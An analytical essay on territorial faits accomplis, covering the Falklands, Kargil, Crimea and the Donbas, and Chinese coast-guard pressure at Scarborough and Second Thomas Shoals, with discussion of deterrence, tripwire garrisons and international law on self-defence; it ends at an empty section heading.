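The one island seizure that led to war was unusual. On 2 April 1982, Argentina's military government landed troops on the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina had long claimed. The islands had about 1,800 residents, most of British descent, and a garrison of fewer than 100 marines and sailors. The Argentine troops had orders to avoid killing members of the garrison, which surrendered that morning with no British deaths.

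The junta had some reason to expect Britain to accept the loss. In 1976 Argentina set up a base on Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island much farther south, and Britain protested but left it there. In 1981 the British government announced that it would withdraw the *Endurance*, its ice patrol ship in the region. Argentina's president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, later told the journalist Oriana Fallaci that he had considered a British military response very improbable.

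Britain's first warships sailed within three days, and its forces recaptured the islands by 14 June. The war killed 649 Argentine servicemen, 255 British servicemen and three islanders. The United States, which the junta had hoped would stay neutral, gave Britain fuel, missiles and intelligence.

Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, calls the Falklands a classic case of a leader who miscalculated because he believed the other side would not fight, not because he thought he had a military advantage. Southern Thule was a poor guide to how Britain would respond because nobody lived there, whereas accepting the seizure of the Falklands in 1982 would have left 1,800 of Britain's people under a military dictatorship. The junta had avoided bloodshed, but pictures of captured marines lying face down in the road still humiliated Britain.

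Kofman also argues that the military balance matters much less in these gambles than American planners think. That is probably true of Argentina's decision to seize the Falklands, but the balance mattered a great deal to whether Britain could retake them. Britain needed two aircraft carriers to do so, and it had agreed to sell one to Australia and planned to retire the other. The junta had intended to invade later in the year but acted early after a quarrel over Argentine scrap-metal workers on South Georgia, another British island. If the junta had waited, Britain might have been just as willing to fight but unable to.

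Domestic politics gave the junta another reason to act. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a Vanderbilt University study that includes the Falklands as a case, finds that domestic turbulence makes land grabs more likely. It also finds that seizures are more likely to escalate when the leaders who order them run a high risk of overthrow and lack good information. Three days before the landing, police in Buenos Aires broke up a large demonstration against the government. The protest did not cause the invasion, since planning had begun months earlier, but the junta was already unpopular and taking the islands made it briefly popular.

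### Kargil, 1999

Pakistan made a different mistake in Kashmir, which it and India both claim. During the winter of 1998–99, its soldiers crossed the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides the region, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil. Indian troops normally left these posts empty in the coldest months. The posts overlook the road from Srinagar to Leh, a main supply route for Indian forces in Ladakh. India discovered the intruders in early May 1999, and Pakistan said they were Kashmiri militants.

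A small group of generals under the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, had planned the operation, and Pakistanis still argue about how much the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, knew. The generals had seen a similar seizure succeed in 1984, when Indian troops occupied the Siachen Glacier, north of Kargil, and Pakistan could not push them off. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The planners seem to have expected that fear of a nuclear war would restrain India and lead foreign governments to step in and stop the fighting while Pakistan still held the heights.

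India fought back with infantry, heavy artillery and aircraft, but it ordered its forces not to cross the Line of Control. By early July it had retaken several of the most important peaks. On 4 July Sharif met President Bill Clinton in Washington and agreed to withdraw Pakistan's forces. India reported 527 soldiers killed, and Pakistan's army later published the names of 453 of its dead.

Pakistan's planners had apparently assumed that India must either accept the loss or start a much wider war, and they overlooked that India could fight an intense battle on its own side of the line. They were probably right that nuclear weapons would stop India from attacking elsewhere, but this did not help them keep the heights. They also misjudged foreign opinion. Pakistani officials suggested that the boundary was unclear, but both armies had signed maps of it in 1972, and the United States told Pakistan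 to withdraw. Kargil looked like a safe target because it was remote and thinly populated and its posts were empty, but it was not a gray area in Altman's sense.

When Altman made his slides in 2018, nuclear powers had fought each other only twice. China and the Soviet Union fought over a small river island in 1969, and India and Pakistan later fought at Kargil. In both cases the territory was tiny compared with what the two sides could have lost. India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, but that conflict followed a terrorist attack rather than a land grab.

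Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of disputed land explains few of the seizures since 1945. They think states more often seize territory so that others will see them do it, and that many attempts begin with officers who want to advance their careers. Kargil fits this account in one respect, since generals planned it and may not have told their prime minister everything. But the heights also had obvious military value.

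### Land that changes the balance of power

A small seizure can be much more dangerous when the land has military value. Ahmer Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) analyzes land grabs with a formal bargaining model in which the underlying obstacle to a settlement is a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer some division of the land to war, but nobody can hold either one to that division if the balance of power later shifts in its favor.

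In the earlier example, the defender gave up land worth 8 because it still had 42 and expected only 40 from a war. Now suppose the land includes a ridge that would raise the challenger's chance of winning a later war from 50 to 60 percent. Once the challenger has fortified the ridge, the defender can expect only 30 from fighting, so the challenger can keep taking land until the defender has 30 left. The challenger may promise to stop at 8, but it would have no reason to keep the promise. A defender that foresees this should fight at once, while it can still expect 40.

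A challenger that understood this would leave the ridge alone, because it also expects only 40 from a war and already has 50. War therefore requires a mistake, such as failing to see how important the ridge is to the other side. At Kargil, the frozen posts mattered to India because an enemy that stayed above the road could have threatened India's hold on a much larger region.

### Why seizures became smaller

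The usual explanation for the decline of conquest is that states came to see it as illegitimate. In a 2001 article, the political scientist Mark Zacher traced the rise of the territorial integrity norm, the shared rule that states may not change borders by force, through the League of Nations and the UN Charter. On this view, governments mostly stopped taking land because they accepted the rule or feared the consequences of breaking it.

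In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman disputes the view that a norm against conquest caused its decline. He argues that the constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war, not on taking territory as such. A norm against conquest forbids seizing an empty island as much as seizing a province. If the norm had caused the decline, both should have become rarer, but seizures of small, undefended places did not. He therefore regards the change in conquest as a symptom of war's decline, not a cause of it.

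This is a good argument, but the two explanations are hard to separate. In 1991 a large coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait with the Security Council's authorization, and many of its members said they were defending the rule against conquest. If challengers avoid large conquests because they fear such a response, the norm is part of what makes large conquests dangerous. The preference for gray areas also fits both explanations. Seizing land in a gray area reduces the risk of war and lets a government claim that it has broken no rule because the land was already its own.

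Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, considers whether conquest might return. He suggests it may have declined because of American leadership, freer trade, the spread of democracy, and economic changes that made land less valuable and war more costly, as well as the norm against it. He thinks the political restraints on conquest are weakening, but expects most borders to hold. He estimates that about 80 percent of pairs of neighboring states have never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least 20 years ago. Only 24 pairs, about 7 percent, have active disputes that have involved military action in the past two decades. Most of the danger is therefore in a few places, which is another reason not to apply an average war rate to every border.

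Maass worries more about small seizures, because one may lead to another. In *Salami Tactics* he describes how an American agent encouraged a rebellion in Spanish West Florida in 1810, after which President James Madison annexed the Baton Rouge area. American forces took Mobile in 1813 without a fight. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured every remaining Spanish fort in Florida except St. Augustine. Spain feared that a war would destroy its collapsing American empire, so it ceded Florida the next year and wanted a firm border with Spanish Mexico in return. Spain also faced the commitment problem, since the United States renounced Texas in the same treaty but was asking Mexico to move the border west six years later.

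A dataset that lists each seizure separately would record Baton Rouge and Mobile as two modest gains, though both were part of a campaign that took all of Florida. Maass also predicts that a state may seize land even when it expects to be punished, if the gains are large enough and its rival is unlikely to reverse the seizure. Sanctions may then follow every seizure without preventing the next. But he chose Florida and his other main case, Russian expansion in Georgia and Ukraine, because they fit the model closely, so they illustrate how salami tactics work but can't show how often small seizures grow into large ones.

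### Missing cases and borderline ones

The most serious limit of the data is that they omit seizures that deterrence prevented. Suppose there are 100 places a challenger might want, 50 of them well guarded. Seizing a guarded place would lead to war 80 percent of the time, and seizing an unguarded one 5 percent of the time. If challengers seize 20 unguarded places and one guarded place, they should expect 1.8 wars, a rate of about 9 percent. But a state that picked one of the 100 places at random would face a 42.5 percent risk of war. The rate in the record is low because challengers chose their targets carefully, so a government that takes it as a reason to be less careful may start a war.

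Because there are so few wars, the results also depend on how conflicts are coded. The Correlates of War project lists the Falklands and Kargil conflicts as wars, but the death tolls usually given for them are 904 and 980 servicemen. Strictly applying a threshold of 1,000 deaths to those figures would reduce the number of island seizures that led to war from one to none.

Intentions can also be unclear. The junta's early plans called for withdrawing most of the invasion force and negotiating with Britain from a stronger position, and some of Kargil's planners may have wanted the heights mainly as a bargaining chip. Both operations were clearly land grabs, but researchers have to guess in less famous cases. Gains that involve no seizure from anyone are also hard to classify. Altman asks whether China's building of artificial islands in the South China Sea is coercion or a fait accompli. Fait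 accompli seems more accurate, but a list of land grabs will miss much of this island building.

### Whether tripwires deter

Challengers increasingly prefer ungarrisoned land, which supports Altman's case for tripwires because it suggests that even a small garrison makes them choose other targets. But governments tend to garrison places they value and would fight for anyway, so the value of the place, rather than the soldiers, may explain some of the apparent effect.

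Dan Reiter and Paul Poast take the opposite view in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021). They argue that a small force is too weak to stop an attacker from quickly taking what it wants, and that the deaths of its soldiers may not bring their country into a larger war. A challenger that understands this has little reason to be deterred. They recommend forces large enough to change the local balance of power. The start of the Korean War fits their argument, since North Korea invaded in June 1950 even though about 500 American military advisers were in South Korea.

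The Falklands garrison also failed as a deterrent. Argentina captured the soldiers instead of killing them, which is one way a challenger can weaken a tripwire. Britain went to war anyway, so the threat behind the tripwire was real, but the junta had not believed it. Britain later stationed a much larger force on the islands, with fighter aircraft and a new airfield. Argentina has not attacked again, but its military government fell in 1983, so the larger garrison may not be the reason.

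The Kargil case gives more support for using small garrisons. Pakistan's plan depended on finding the posts empty, and a few soldiers in each could have raised the alarm months earlier. They would also have forced the intruders to start shooting, ending any hope of a quiet seizure. Neither benefit depends on anyone believing that the soldiers' deaths would set off a wider war.

Reiter and Poast disagree with Altman partly because they focus on different situations. They are mainly interested in troops that a powerful state sends to protect an ally from a serious attack, whereas many of the seizures in Altman's data involve land that its owner could have garrisoned itself. A country is more likely to fight over its own soldiers and territory than over someone else's, and the record of third parties in island seizures gives an ally little reason to count on its protector.

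Kofman takes a position between the two. He approves of Sweden's decision to put a small force on Gotland, its large island in the Baltic Sea, and notes that Russia has done much the same in the Kuril Islands, some of which Japan claims. He considers this the right, though not foolproof, response to the threat of a land grab, and thinks that adding more troops soon brings much less benefit. Challengers most often seize places such as uninhabited islands and mountain passes, where he points out that it is difficult to station a tripwire force or convince a rival that the land is worth a war.

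## Crimea, 2014: an annexation almost without fighting

When Russia took the Crimean peninsula from Ukraine in early 2014, it gained about 10,000 square miles and two million people, and Ukraine had at least 15,000 troops there. By contrast, most of the places that states have seized since 1945 were small, with few people and no garrison. The Army War College podcast mentions only one Ukrainian casualty. *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine*, a RAND study (Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues, 2017), puts the toll at perhaps six deaths, including some in clashes between rival groups.

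### From 22 February to 18 March

Soviet leaders transferred Crimea from Russia to Ukraine in 1954, when both were Soviet republics. Most Crimeans spoke Russian, and Russia's Black Sea Fleet kept its base at Sevastopol. Agreements from 1997 allowed the fleet up to 25,000 personnel. Russia had to report its planned maximum each year, and for 2014 it reported 10,936. The fleet's units had to stay at their sites and coordinate any movement outside them with Ukraine.

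On 22 February 2014, President Viktor Yanukovych lost power after months of protest in Kyiv, which began when he refused to sign an agreement with the European Union. Pro-Western parties formed an interim government. President Vladimir Putin later said that he told his security chiefs that night to "start working on the return of Crimea to the Russian Federation".

Between 24 and 26 February, Sevastopol's city council installed a Russian citizen as mayor, Russian armored vehicles drove into the city square in breach of the basing rules, and a ship brought about 200 special forces soldiers. Putin then ordered a snap exercise of 150,000 troops inside Russia, which hid the movement of other units toward Crimea. When Ukraine protested about the fleet's movements, Russia said it was protecting its bases. Ukraine could have put reliable guards on Crimea's parliament and airports, but its new cabinet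 did not take office until 27 February.

Before dawn on 27 February, armed men without insignia seized the Crimean parliament and raised a Russian flag. They posed as a local self-defence militia, and security cameras recorded local police helping them in. Paramilitaries rounded up deputies, who made Sergei Aksyonov, the leader of a small pro-Russian party, head of the regional government and called a referendum on greater autonomy for 25 May. Russia later argued in court that nothing showed the gunmen were Russian soldiers, although its defence minister had said in a documentary that they were.

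Between 28 February and 5 March, Russian troops took Simferopol airport, surrounded Ukrainian bases, blockaded the navy in port and cut off power to some units. Eight attack helicopters crossed the border without permission, but Ukraine scrambled fighters and deterred more helicopters from following. This was one of the few times Ukrainian forces obstructed the operation, and they did so without firing. On 1 March the upper house of Russia's parliament authorized Putin to use troops in Ukraine, and Ukraine put its forces on alert. On 4 March Putin denied that Russian soldiers were taking part or that he planned to annex Crimea.

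**6–18 March.** Russia brought in artillery, air defenses and anti-ship missiles, which left Ukraine no realistic chance of a counterattack. The Crimean parliament voted to join Russia and brought the referendum forward to 16 March. The ballot offered union with Russia or a return to Crimea's 1992 constitution, with no option to keep the existing arrangement. Officials reported 96.77 percent for union on a turnout of 83.1 percent. On 18 March Putin signed a treaty of annexation and said he could not recall "an intervention occurring without a single shot or human casualties", and a Ukrainian serviceman was shot dead in Simferopol the same day.

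Russian forces took the remaining bases over the following week, mostly without resistance. Many Ukrainian soldiers had homes and families in Crimea, and Russia offered them better pay. Of 18,000 soldiers and family members, only 6,500 chose to leave for the rest of Ukraine.

In April Putin admitted that "the Russian servicemen did back the Crimean self-defence forces". By then the denials had served their purpose of obscuring Russia's aims, though they had not hidden the soldiers' identity from Kyiv, where ministers were already discussing Russian special forces on 28 February. Kofman and colleagues think that Western officials took the denials as a sign that Moscow might settle for less than annexation, and that the denials also gave Russia a way to withdraw if the operation went badly.

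### Why Ukraine did not shoot

Euromaidan Press' *Could Ukraine have fought off Crimean occupation?* (2019) includes an abridged transcript of the Ukrainian security council's meeting on 28 February 2014. The acting defense minister, Ihor Teniukh, said that at most 2,000 of the 15,000 troops in Crimea would obey an order to fire. He could gather about 5,000 capable soldiers from the whole country, while Russia had 38,000 near the border. "Today we do not have an army," he told the council. The prime minister added that the treasury was empty.

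The ministers also feared that shooting would give Russia a pretext. They remembered Georgia, where Russia had invaded in 2008 after fighting in a breakaway region. During the meeting the speaker of Russia's lower house telephoned with a threat from Putin, which the ministers took to mean that Russia might send troops beyond Crimea. American and German officials had advised Ukraine not to act. The acting president, Oleksandr Turchynov, proposed martial law and cast the only vote for it. He nevertheless ordered mobilization and told troops to use their weapons if anyone stormed their bases.

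A rough calculation shows why restraint seemed sensible. Suppose the council valued Crimea at a tenth of the whole country and thought fighting had a 20 percent chance of saving it. The expected gain from fighting would be 2 percent of the country's value. Even ignoring casualties, fighting would be worthwhile only if it added less than about 2 percentage points to the risk of losing everything else. The calculation leaves out the possibility that giving up Crimea would make a later attack more likely.

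The council may also have overestimated the Russian force. Teniukh said more than 20,000 Russian combat troops were already in Crimea, but Ukraine later told a court the total was 18,430 on 12 March. Kofman and colleagues describe the force that boxed in the Ukrainians in late February as one incomplete naval infantry brigade and several hundred special forces soldiers, with no tanks. Ukraine had 41 tanks on the peninsula. A prompt defense of the airports and ferry port might have slowed the operation, but only if the garrison had obeyed orders. It might also have provoked the wider invasion the council feared.

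The annexation of Crimea is evidence against the idea that a garrison acts as a tripwire. Ukraine's garrison there was large, but Russia could surround it without attacking it, and the Ukrainian government feared what would follow if its troops fired first.

### Above the legal threshold

Many governments and most international lawyers regarded the seizure as aggression, and many lawyers also considered it an armed attack. The lack of shooting does not change this, because the International Court of Justice looks at an operation's scale and effects, and thousands of regular soldiers took a region from another state. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression also covers troops stationed abroad by consent who break the terms of that consent. Ukraine therefore had a strong claim to use force in self-defence, and other states could lawfully have helped if it had asked.

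No other state was obliged to fight for Ukraine. It was not in NATO, and in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States had promised to respect its borders but not to defend them. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against the referendum. On 27 March the General Assembly declared the referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Russia had crossed the legal threshold but stayed below the point at which Ukraine or anyone else would go to war.

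Russia's justifications were hard to reconcile with its denials, since it could not both have no troops involved and have sent them by invitation.

| Russia's justification | Reply |
|---|---|
| It was protecting its citizens, Russian speakers and the fleet | It produced no convincing evidence of a real threat to the fleet, and a rescue of citizens would not justify annexation |
| Yanukovych and Aksyonov asked for help | Yanukovych had fled and no longer governed, and a regional leader cannot invite foreign troops |
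| Its troops stayed within the agreed limit of 25,000 | The agreements also limited where they could go, and gave them no right to police Crimea |
| Crimeans exercised self-determination | They already had autonomy, and they voted under the control of foreign troops |
| Kosovo had separated from Serbia after NATO's intervention | Kosovo declared independence almost nine years later and did not join an intervening state |

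The comparison with Kosovo has some force as a charge of hypocrisy, because NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 without the Security Council's authorization, but that unlawful intervention does not make Russia's lawful. Russia's point about troop numbers is a more typical gray-zone argument, because the agreement's high ceiling let Russia nearly double its force while claiming to comply.

### When Russian control began

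In *Ukraine v. Russia (re Crimea)* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had effective control of Crimea from 27 February 2014, the day its soldiers took the parliament. Russia had argued that it had no jurisdiction there until the treaty of 18 March. "Effective control" here means control of an area, which makes a state answerable for human rights there. The test for attributing an armed group's attacks to a state is different.

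The judges relied on the growth in Russian troop numbers and on Ukraine's detailed account of how those troops had blocked bases and disarmed units. Russia could have tried to refute this account with its deployment records but did not produce them. The judges also gave special weight to Putin's later admissions, because officials rarely make false statements against their own government's interest. The court therefore rejected Russia's denials, but it ruled more than six years after the annexation.

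The European Court of Human Rights declined to rule on whether the annexation was lawful because neither government had asked it to. Kleczkowska (2021), in *Where Is the European Court of Human Rights Heading?*, questions whether it avoided the issue. The court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Russia's claim that Crimea had separated by itself. Miklasová (2025), in *Ukr. v. Russ. (Re Crimea) (Eur. Ct. H.R.)*, reports that in 2024 the judges unanimously found Russia responsible for a pattern of human rights violations in Crimea.

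### Whether a completed seizure becomes legally settled

Lawyers on both sides of this debate agree that a state cannot gain title to territory by force, however long it stays. They disagree about whether the victim can still use force to recover the land years later.

Writing after Azerbaijan's 2020 war to recover land in and around Nagorno-Karabakh that Armenian forces had held since the early 1990s, Akande and Tzanakopoulos argue in *Legal* that an occupation resulting from an unlawful armed attack is itself a continuing armed attack, so the victim can still use force in self-defence. The 1974 definition of aggression lists such an occupation, and governments generally accept that a victim may respond after a delay. British forces took 23 days to reach the Falklands, and more than five months passed before a coalition fought to free Kuwait. Neither response would have been self-defence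 if the attack had ended when the invaders stopped advancing.

Tom Ruys and Felipe Rodríguez Silvestre take the opposite view, that the right of self-defence lapses once an occupier has administered the territory peacefully for a long time and a new status quo has formed. Article 51 applies if an attack "occurs", and they read this as a limited period. States must also settle territorial disputes peacefully and respect armistice lines they have agreed to. Few states have claimed self-defence when trying to recover land after a long occupation.

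Akande and Tzanakopoulos reply that this view gives no clear cutoff. It might even make a liberation like that of France in 1944, four years after its defeat, unlawful today. They accept that force must be a last resort, but think that years of failed diplomacy can show that nothing else will work, so the passage of time would count against the aggressor. Their rule does not cover every old grievance. Argentina could not use it to justify invading the Falklands, for example, because Britain took control of the islands in 1833, long before the Charter banned the use of force.

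Their argument about continuing attacks is convincing. Under it, the challenger could not end the victim's rights by waiting, which removes a major advantage of the fait accompli. But if a long peace strengthens the case for force, old ceasefire lines become less secure, and both sides may claim to be the original victim. Requiring strong evidence that negotiation has failed would be safer, especially where the parties have agreed to a ceasefire.

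For Crimea, the debate mattered most between 2014 and 2022. Ukraine never accepted the new border, and the ceasefire agreements of 2014 and 2015 concerned the Donbas, not Crimea. On Akande and Tzanakopoulos's view, Ukraine kept its right to recover the peninsula by force. Since February 2022 it has also been defending itself against a full-scale invasion, so its right to strike Russian forces in Crimea no longer depends on this argument.

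### The Donbas

Russia tried a different method in the Donbas, the industrial region of eastern Ukraine that includes Donetsk and Luhansk. It backed local agitators, businessmen and protesters, hoping to make Ukraine accept a federal system through which Moscow could influence Ukraine's regions. When Ukraine arrested protest leaders, armed men, some of them Russian citizens, took over the movement. Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer who had helped round up the Crimean deputies, became one of their commanders.

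This time Ukraine fought, and Russia lacked the advantages it had in Crimea. It had no naval base in the Donbas and no narrow strip of land to close. The European Court of Human Rights (2025) dates the start of hostilities to 11 May 2014. On 17 July a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over the region, killing all 298 people on board. In late August, as Ukrainian forces gained ground, Russia sent in regular units to avert the separatists' defeat. Fighting continued at a lower level until 2022. The UN estimates that the conflict had killed about 14,000 people by then.

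Kofman and colleagues conclude that Russia achieved its main aims in the Donbas, but had to commit much more than it wanted. Deniable forces required few resources, but they were hard to control and too weak to win without the army.

### Did success in Crimea lead to the invasion of 2022?

On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine openly from several directions. It may have done so because it had concluded from Crimea in 2014 that Ukraine would not fight and that the West would not respond severely. The first Western sanctions over Crimea were limited, and Russia seems to have expected another quick collapse when it first attacked Kyiv. Charap, Geist and colleagues (2021), in *Russia's Military Interventions*, suggest that success in Syria may have made Russian leaders more willing to consider distant interventions. Crimea could have had a similar effect, though their finding does not show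 that it did.

There are good reasons to doubt that this was the main cause. Kofman and colleagues judged in 2017 that Russian leaders probably saw Crimea as an operation they could not easily repeat. They had also seen in the Donbas that Ukrainians would fight. If Russian leaders expected an easy victory in 2022, they had to ignore the war in the Donbas, which was more recent than the Crimean operation and had lasted much longer.

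Both wars may instead have come from the same aim and the same misjudgment. Russia wanted to control Ukraine's alignment, and taking Crimea did not achieve this. The annexation removed many pro-Russian voters from Ukrainian elections and turned many other Ukrainians against Moscow. In remarks reported by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Michael Kofman says Russian planners saw Ukrainian politics as a contest among elites and assumed that foreigners must be behind any popular movement. That belief could have misled them in 2022 even without the Crimean operation. On this account, Russia invaded in 2022 partly because its earlier efforts had failed.

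The military link is easier to establish. Russian forces advanced from Crimea in 2022 and within days had taken much of southern Ukraine, including the city of Kherson. Crimea was like the ridge in the earlier example, a gain that made the next attack easier. But Ukraine used the intervening years to rebuild its army. It could find only about 5,000 capable soldiers in 2014, but it held Kyiv in 2022. Kofman writes in *The Russia-Ukraine War* that this defense did not match prewar expectations. Fighting for Crimea in 2014 might have discouraged Russia from trying again, or it might have brought the larger invasion eight years earlier, when Ukraine was much less able to survive it.

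## Scarborough and Second Thomas Shoals: pressure by coast guard, 2012 to 2026

Since 2012, China has pressed the Philippines over two reefs in the South China Sea with water cannon, ramming and, once, axes, but without gunfire. Scarborough Shoal, which China has controlled since that year, is a triangle of reef and rocks around a lagoon, about 120 nautical miles west of Luzon, the main Philippine island. At Second Thomas Shoal, roughly 105 nautical miles west of the island of Palawan, a small Philippine garrison lives aboard the *Sierra Madre*, a rusting landing ship from the Second World War.

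The Philippines deliberately grounded the BRP Sierra Madre on Second Thomas Shoal in 1999, four years after China occupied nearby Mischief Reef. The grounding was itself a small fait accompli, and China still demands that the Philippines remove the ship.

### Which attacks the American treaty covers

Under the Mutual Defense Treaty of 1951, the Philippines and the United States each promise to "act to meet the common dangers" if the other suffers an armed attack in the Pacific. Like NATO's Article 5, this does not require either country to send troops. The treaty covers each country's home territory, the Pacific islands under its jurisdiction, and its armed forces, public vessels and aircraft in the Pacific.

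The treaty's application to disputed reefs is less clear. *Nothing-Burger?* (Loja and Bagares, 2024) traces the American position through declassified cables. In 1975 the State Department told its embassy in Manila that the treaty did not apply to an attack on the Spratly Islands, the group around Second Thomas Shoal, or on Philippine troops stationed there. Washington did not recognize Philippine sovereignty over those islands, but it thought the treaty could cover an attack on a Philippine navy ship on the high seas. Joint guidelines of May 2023 went further, stating that an armed attack on either country's forces, coast guard, aircraft or public vessels "anywhere in the South China Sea" would invoke the treaty.

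Loja and Bagares conclude that the treaty protects the garrison at Second Thomas Shoal, because the *Sierra Madre* is a navy ship and no state can own the reef beneath it. They think a fight over Scarborough would be a territorial dispute outside the American obligation, which seems too narrow a reading. The United States probably has no duty to help retake Scarborough, but the guidelines protect Philippine ships anywhere in the South China Sea, so the treaty should cover an armed attack on a coast guard vessel near the shoal.

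American officials have therefore become much clearer about who is protected and where. They have not explained what counts as an armed attack, and that definition matters most when the attacker is a coast guard ship using a water cannon.

### The 2016 award and China's claim to be policing

In 2013 the Philippines took China to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in July 2016 the tribunal ruled mostly in the Philippines' favor. It found that China had no legal basis for claiming more than the convention allows within its "nine-dash line", the boundary on Chinese maps that encloses nearly all of the South China Sea. It also held that Second Thomas Shoal lies within the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, where the Philippines has the rights to fish and seabed resources. The tribunal could not rule on who owns the rocks at Scarborough, but it found that China had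 unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing there.

| | Scarborough Shoal | Second Thomas Shoal |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state | A few rocks stay above water at high tide | Under water at high tide |
| Sovereignty | Disputed, and the tribunal had no power to decide | No state can claim it as territory |
| Who holds it | China, since 2012 | The Philippines, since 1999 |
| Main Chinese aim | Keeping Philippine ships out | Getting the *Sierra Madre* removed |

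China took no part in the case and rejects the award. On the award's tenth anniversary, China's foreign ministry called it "an illegal and void scrap of paper", according to Asia Society, an American policy institute. China claims sovereignty over the islands and jurisdiction over the waters, so it describes its coast guard as policing intruders. But the tribunal considered the standoff at Second Thomas Shoal a military activity, and declined to rule on it because China had excluded such activities from arbitration.

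If China did have jurisdiction, forcing out a trespasser could be ordinary law enforcement. Claiming jurisdiction also lets China treat routine events as evidence of its authority. After a clash at Second Thomas Shoal in July 2026, China's coast guard said it had "permitted" the Philippines to evacuate a wounded sailor and had supervised the transfer. The Philippines replied that it needed nobody's permission in its own exclusive economic zone.

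### How China gained control of Scarborough

In April 2012 the Philippine navy's largest warship, a former American coast guard cutter, found eight Chinese fishing boats in the Scarborough lagoon. An inspection party discovered giant clams, coral and live sharks aboard. Before the Filipinos could arrest anyone, two unarmed or lightly armed Chinese surveillance ships moved between the warship and the fishing boats. The Philippines soon replaced the warship with a coast guard vessel to calm things down, but using a warship had already given China the chance to accuse it of militarizing a fishing dispute.

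China then sent more government ships and fishing boats than the Philippines could match. It also tightened inspections of Philippine bananas and discouraged Chinese tourists from visiting the Philippines. In June, American diplomats believed they had arranged for both sides to withdraw. The Philippine ships left, but China kept control of the shoal and denies having agreed to the deal. Bloomberg dates China's effective control of Scarborough from this standoff.

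China gained control of Scarborough Shoal by having more ships there and staying longer than the Philippines. Nobody fired a shot, and China did not have to land troops or build anything. The Philippines could return only by pushing past the Chinese ships, which would have made it look like the aggressor.

### Coast guards and militia instead of warships

Noah Robertson, a defense reporter, attributes China's use of its coast guard instead of its navy partly to the American treaty. Yet the gravity test from the Nicaragua case does not distinguish between the two. The coast guard is an arm of the Chinese state and has been under military command since 2018, so if one of its ships sank a Philippine vessel with gunfire, that would be as much an armed attack as if a destroyer had done it.

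The advantage of using coast guard ships is mainly political. They let China present its actions as policing, and the Philippines has to think hard before sending a warship against them. China also relies on a maritime militia of fishing crews. The state trains and pays these crews, and they can crowd a reef while claiming to be civilians.

The methods are as useful as the choice of who carries them out. A crew can adjust the force of a water cannon by aiming it at open sea, a railing or a bridge window. When a ship's path is blocked, its captain must turn back or risk a collision, and each side can blame the other for any contact. People still get hurt. Chinese water cannon injured three Filipino fishermen near Sabina Shoal, close to Second Thomas, in December 2025, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026).

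The treaty cannot fully explain why China avoids gunfire, because China has used similar methods against Vietnam, which has no defense treaty with the United States. In 2014 Chinese ships rammed Vietnamese vessels around an oil rig and sprayed them with water cannons. In 1988, however, the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese in a fight over a Spratly reef. China now has a much larger coast guard and more trade to lose, so it might prefer to avoid gunfire even if the Philippines had no ally.

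The Chinese navy has also been involved. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard ship collided near Scarborough while chasing a Philippine coast guard vessel. *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* (Zheng, 2026) describes a confrontation between the two navies that June. In October, Reuters' *China ratchets up tensions with patrols around disputed shoal* reported that Chinese naval and air forces had held "combat readiness patrols" at Scarborough and had increased them that month. *Philippines Rejects China's Claims of Scarborough Shoal Patrols as Disinformation* (Villamente, 2026) reports that the Philippine military rejected later Chinese claims of such patrols. The coast guard usually does the blocking and spraying, but Chinese warships are close enough to respond if the Philippines sends its own.

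### Marcos's red line and the boarding of 17 June 2024

On 31 May 2024, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. was asked what would lead the Philippines to invoke the treaty. According to the transcript in the Presidential Communications Office's *PBBM*, he answered that if a wilful act killed a Filipino, whether a serviceman or a civilian, his government would consider it "very, very close" to an act of war. He said this would "almost certainly" be a red line.

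Marcos's line was clearer than "armed attack" because a death is easier to recognize. But he hedged twice, and the word "wilful" made the line depend on what the killer intended. He also said that Filipinos had already been injured but nobody had died. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that injuries alone would not trigger the treaty. Robertson reports that the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, declined to discuss hypothetical situations when asked whether the United States would also treat such a death as an act of war.

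On 17 June, seventeen days after the speech, Philippine navy boats brought supplies to the *Sierra Madre*. Chinese coast guards in speedboats surrounded them, boarded two with knives and axes, punctured the inflatable hulls and wrecked navigation equipment. The Philippine military said they also took or destroyed guns. One Filipino sailor lost a thumb. Asia Society says the boarders severed it, while an agency report in Space War says he lost it when a Chinese boat rammed his. China blamed the Philippines and said its crews had acted professionally and with restraint.

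Four days later the Philippine government said it would not invoke the treaty. The executive secretary, Lucas Bersamin, thought the clash was "probably a misunderstanding or an accident", according to JURIST's *Philippines decides against invoking mutual defense treaty with US*, and said the government was not yet ready to classify it as an armed attack. But the defense secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, soon said the boarding was deliberate and called it an aggressive and illegal use of force. Marcos also called it deliberate, but pointed out that nobody had fired a gun.

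This was a defensible reading of the law. Loja and Bagares agreed that the boarding was not an armed attack, and it looks more like a frontier incident than an invasion. Yet American officials hold that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, so by that standard the boarding might have qualified. The officials condemned China and repeated that the treaty applied to Philippine forces, but left it to the Philippines to say whether it had suffered an armed attack.

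The Philippines had good reason not to invoke its mutual defense treaty with the United States after a sailor lost a thumb. If it had done so and the United States had offered only consultations, China would have learned that the treaty was weaker than it looked. A victim that depends on an ally may set a higher threshold for armed attack than the law requires, because it needs a case the ally cannot easily refuse.

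### The evidence about Chinese intent

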